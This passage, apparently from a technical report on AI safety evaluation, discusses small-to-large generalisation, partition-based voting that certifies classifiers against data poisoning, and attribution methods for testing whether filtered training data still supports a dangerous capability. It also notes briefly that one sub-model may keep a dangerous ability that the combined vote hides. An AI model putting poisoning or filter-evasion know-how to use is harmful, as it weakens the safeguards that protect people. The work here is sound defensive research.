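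Developers therefore often experiment on small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether they do by training language models of different sizes on ten datasets. Six datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from data selection methods. On each of six tests, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave a 760-million-parameter model a low loss.

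Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the large model, tracked it closely on most of the tests. On two other tests, the small models' losses were informative even though their answers were no better than guesses. This is encouraging for developers studying a capability that small models can't yet display.

The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, were less reliable. Their losses correlated poorly with the large model's on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. The TriviaQA result calls for particular caution if a developer wants to know whether a few pages taught a model some rare fact. Khaddaj and colleagues also compared whole datasets that differed a lot, a much larger change than removing forty pages from a corpus.

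A high correlation doesn't show that the large model lacks an ability, either. Suppose a small model scores 25 per cent on four-option questions with or without the suspect documents, while a large model scores 70 per cent with them and 45 without. The small model's loss might correctly predict that the documents help, but its accuracy would wrongly suggest that neither dataset gives a model the ability. The large model has some of the ability even without the documents. Rathi and Radford's results also show that the effect of filtering can change with model size. Small models can help the developer decide which large experiment to run, but she has to run the final test on the model she wants to make a claim about.

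### Guarantees built into training

A developer can also train a model in a way that limits how much any few documents can affect it. Differential privacy does this with noise. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses votes instead, to protect image classifiers against attackers who tamper with the training data.

The method splits the training data into $k$ separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or removing one never moves the others. Training is deterministic, so the same part always produces the same model. Each model votes on how to classify an input, and the method returns the answer with the most votes.

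Removing one example changes one part, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by 2. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning answer $c$ on input $x$, the result will therefore stay the same after any

$$\bar{\rho}(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\bigl(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\bigr)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

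insertions or deletions. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival answer comes earlier in a fixed order and 0 otherwise, because the earlier answer wins a tie.

Suppose 1,000 models answer a multiple-choice question, with 640 votes for A, 300 for B and 60 for the other options. A leads B by 340, so changing up to 170 votes cannot alter the result. If 170 models switched from A to B, each answer would have 470 votes and A would win the tie.

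This covers every set of 170 documents, including sets whose members interact. No search could establish that for an ordinary neural network. Exact copies of a document always go to the same part, so deleting all of them can change only one vote, but paraphrases can end up in different parts, and each one counts separately.

On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the figure was nine. Splitting the data more finely gives more votes but leaves each model less to learn from. If a model needs at least 100 examples to learn a task, a dataset with 50,000 relevant examples can support at most 500 models that learn it. There may not be much room to improve the method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its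 conjecture holds, the method is within a constant factor of the best possible when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

The guarantee still doesn't show that a capability is absent. If the 1,000 models vote for the correct answer to a dangerous question, it shows that the capability would remain after the removal of any 170 documents. If they vote for a wrong answer, it shows that no set of 170 changes would correct that answer. The guarantee doesn't cover other questions or 171 changes, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning the models on a thousand new documents.

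One model can also have the capability even when the combined vote is wrong. Suppose the only page that explains a dangerous reaction goes to part 412. Model 412 may learn the reaction, but the other 999 models outvote it and the combined system gives a harmless answer. Anyone with access to the separate models could use model 412 instead.

The method is also hard to apply to a language model, which writes long answers instead of choosing among a few classes. A thousand models, each trained on a thousandth of the corpus, would probably be poor at most things. They may well be unable to combine facts from different documents, since any two given documents would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being used to train the same model. But that would limit useful abilities as well as dangerous ones.

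### What attribution can add

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates data filtering among the most durable safeguards for models whose weights are public. It also says that research hasn't yet established "which training content leads to which capabilities", a question attribution can help answer.

The simplest use of attribution here is to refute a claim that the training data contains no support for a capability. Suppose a developer says her filter removed everything that could teach a model a certain synthesis. An attribution tool ranks a group of old forum threads highly, and a new model trained without them does clearly worse on the synthesis. This shows that her claim was false and that the filter missed those threads.

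Attribution can also help researchers choose which documents to remove in a retraining test. Removing the obvious ones may not be enough, as the grammar experiments showed. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering training data by its estimated influence on a capability rather than its subject. This could catch text that looks harmless. The new model would still need testing, because a poor ranking would lead researchers to remove the wrong documents.

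Small models may be good enough to produce these rankings. In image classification, Khaddaj and colleagues used attribution scores from small networks to predict how a large network's loss would change with its training data. On ImageNet, predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.21 when the scores came from the large network itself. Using scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller lowered the correlation only to 0.19. The developer could therefore save compute by using a small network and lose little accuracy, but even the large network's own scores predicted the effects poorly.

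An empty search can also be some evidence of absence if the developer has measured how often the search finds support that exists. The planted procedures described earlier would measure this for documents that state the answer. To test other kinds of support, she could split some procedures between two documents and scatter others as hints across a thousand. Someone who doesn't know what she planted should run the search, and she would have to check that the model learned each procedure, since otherwise the data contains no support to find. She might then report that the search found 90 per cent of the procedures stated in full, 40 per cent of the split ones and 5 per cent of the scattered ones. Readers could use these rates to decide how much weight to give an empty result, depending on the kind of support that worries them.

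Such a search works best alongside elicitation. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the model has the capability, and that elicitation would reveal it 90 per cent of the time. If elicitation finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.4 per cent. If an independent search with a power of 36 per cent also finds nothing, it falls to 1.6 per cent. The second drop is smaller if the two methods tend to miss the same capabilities.
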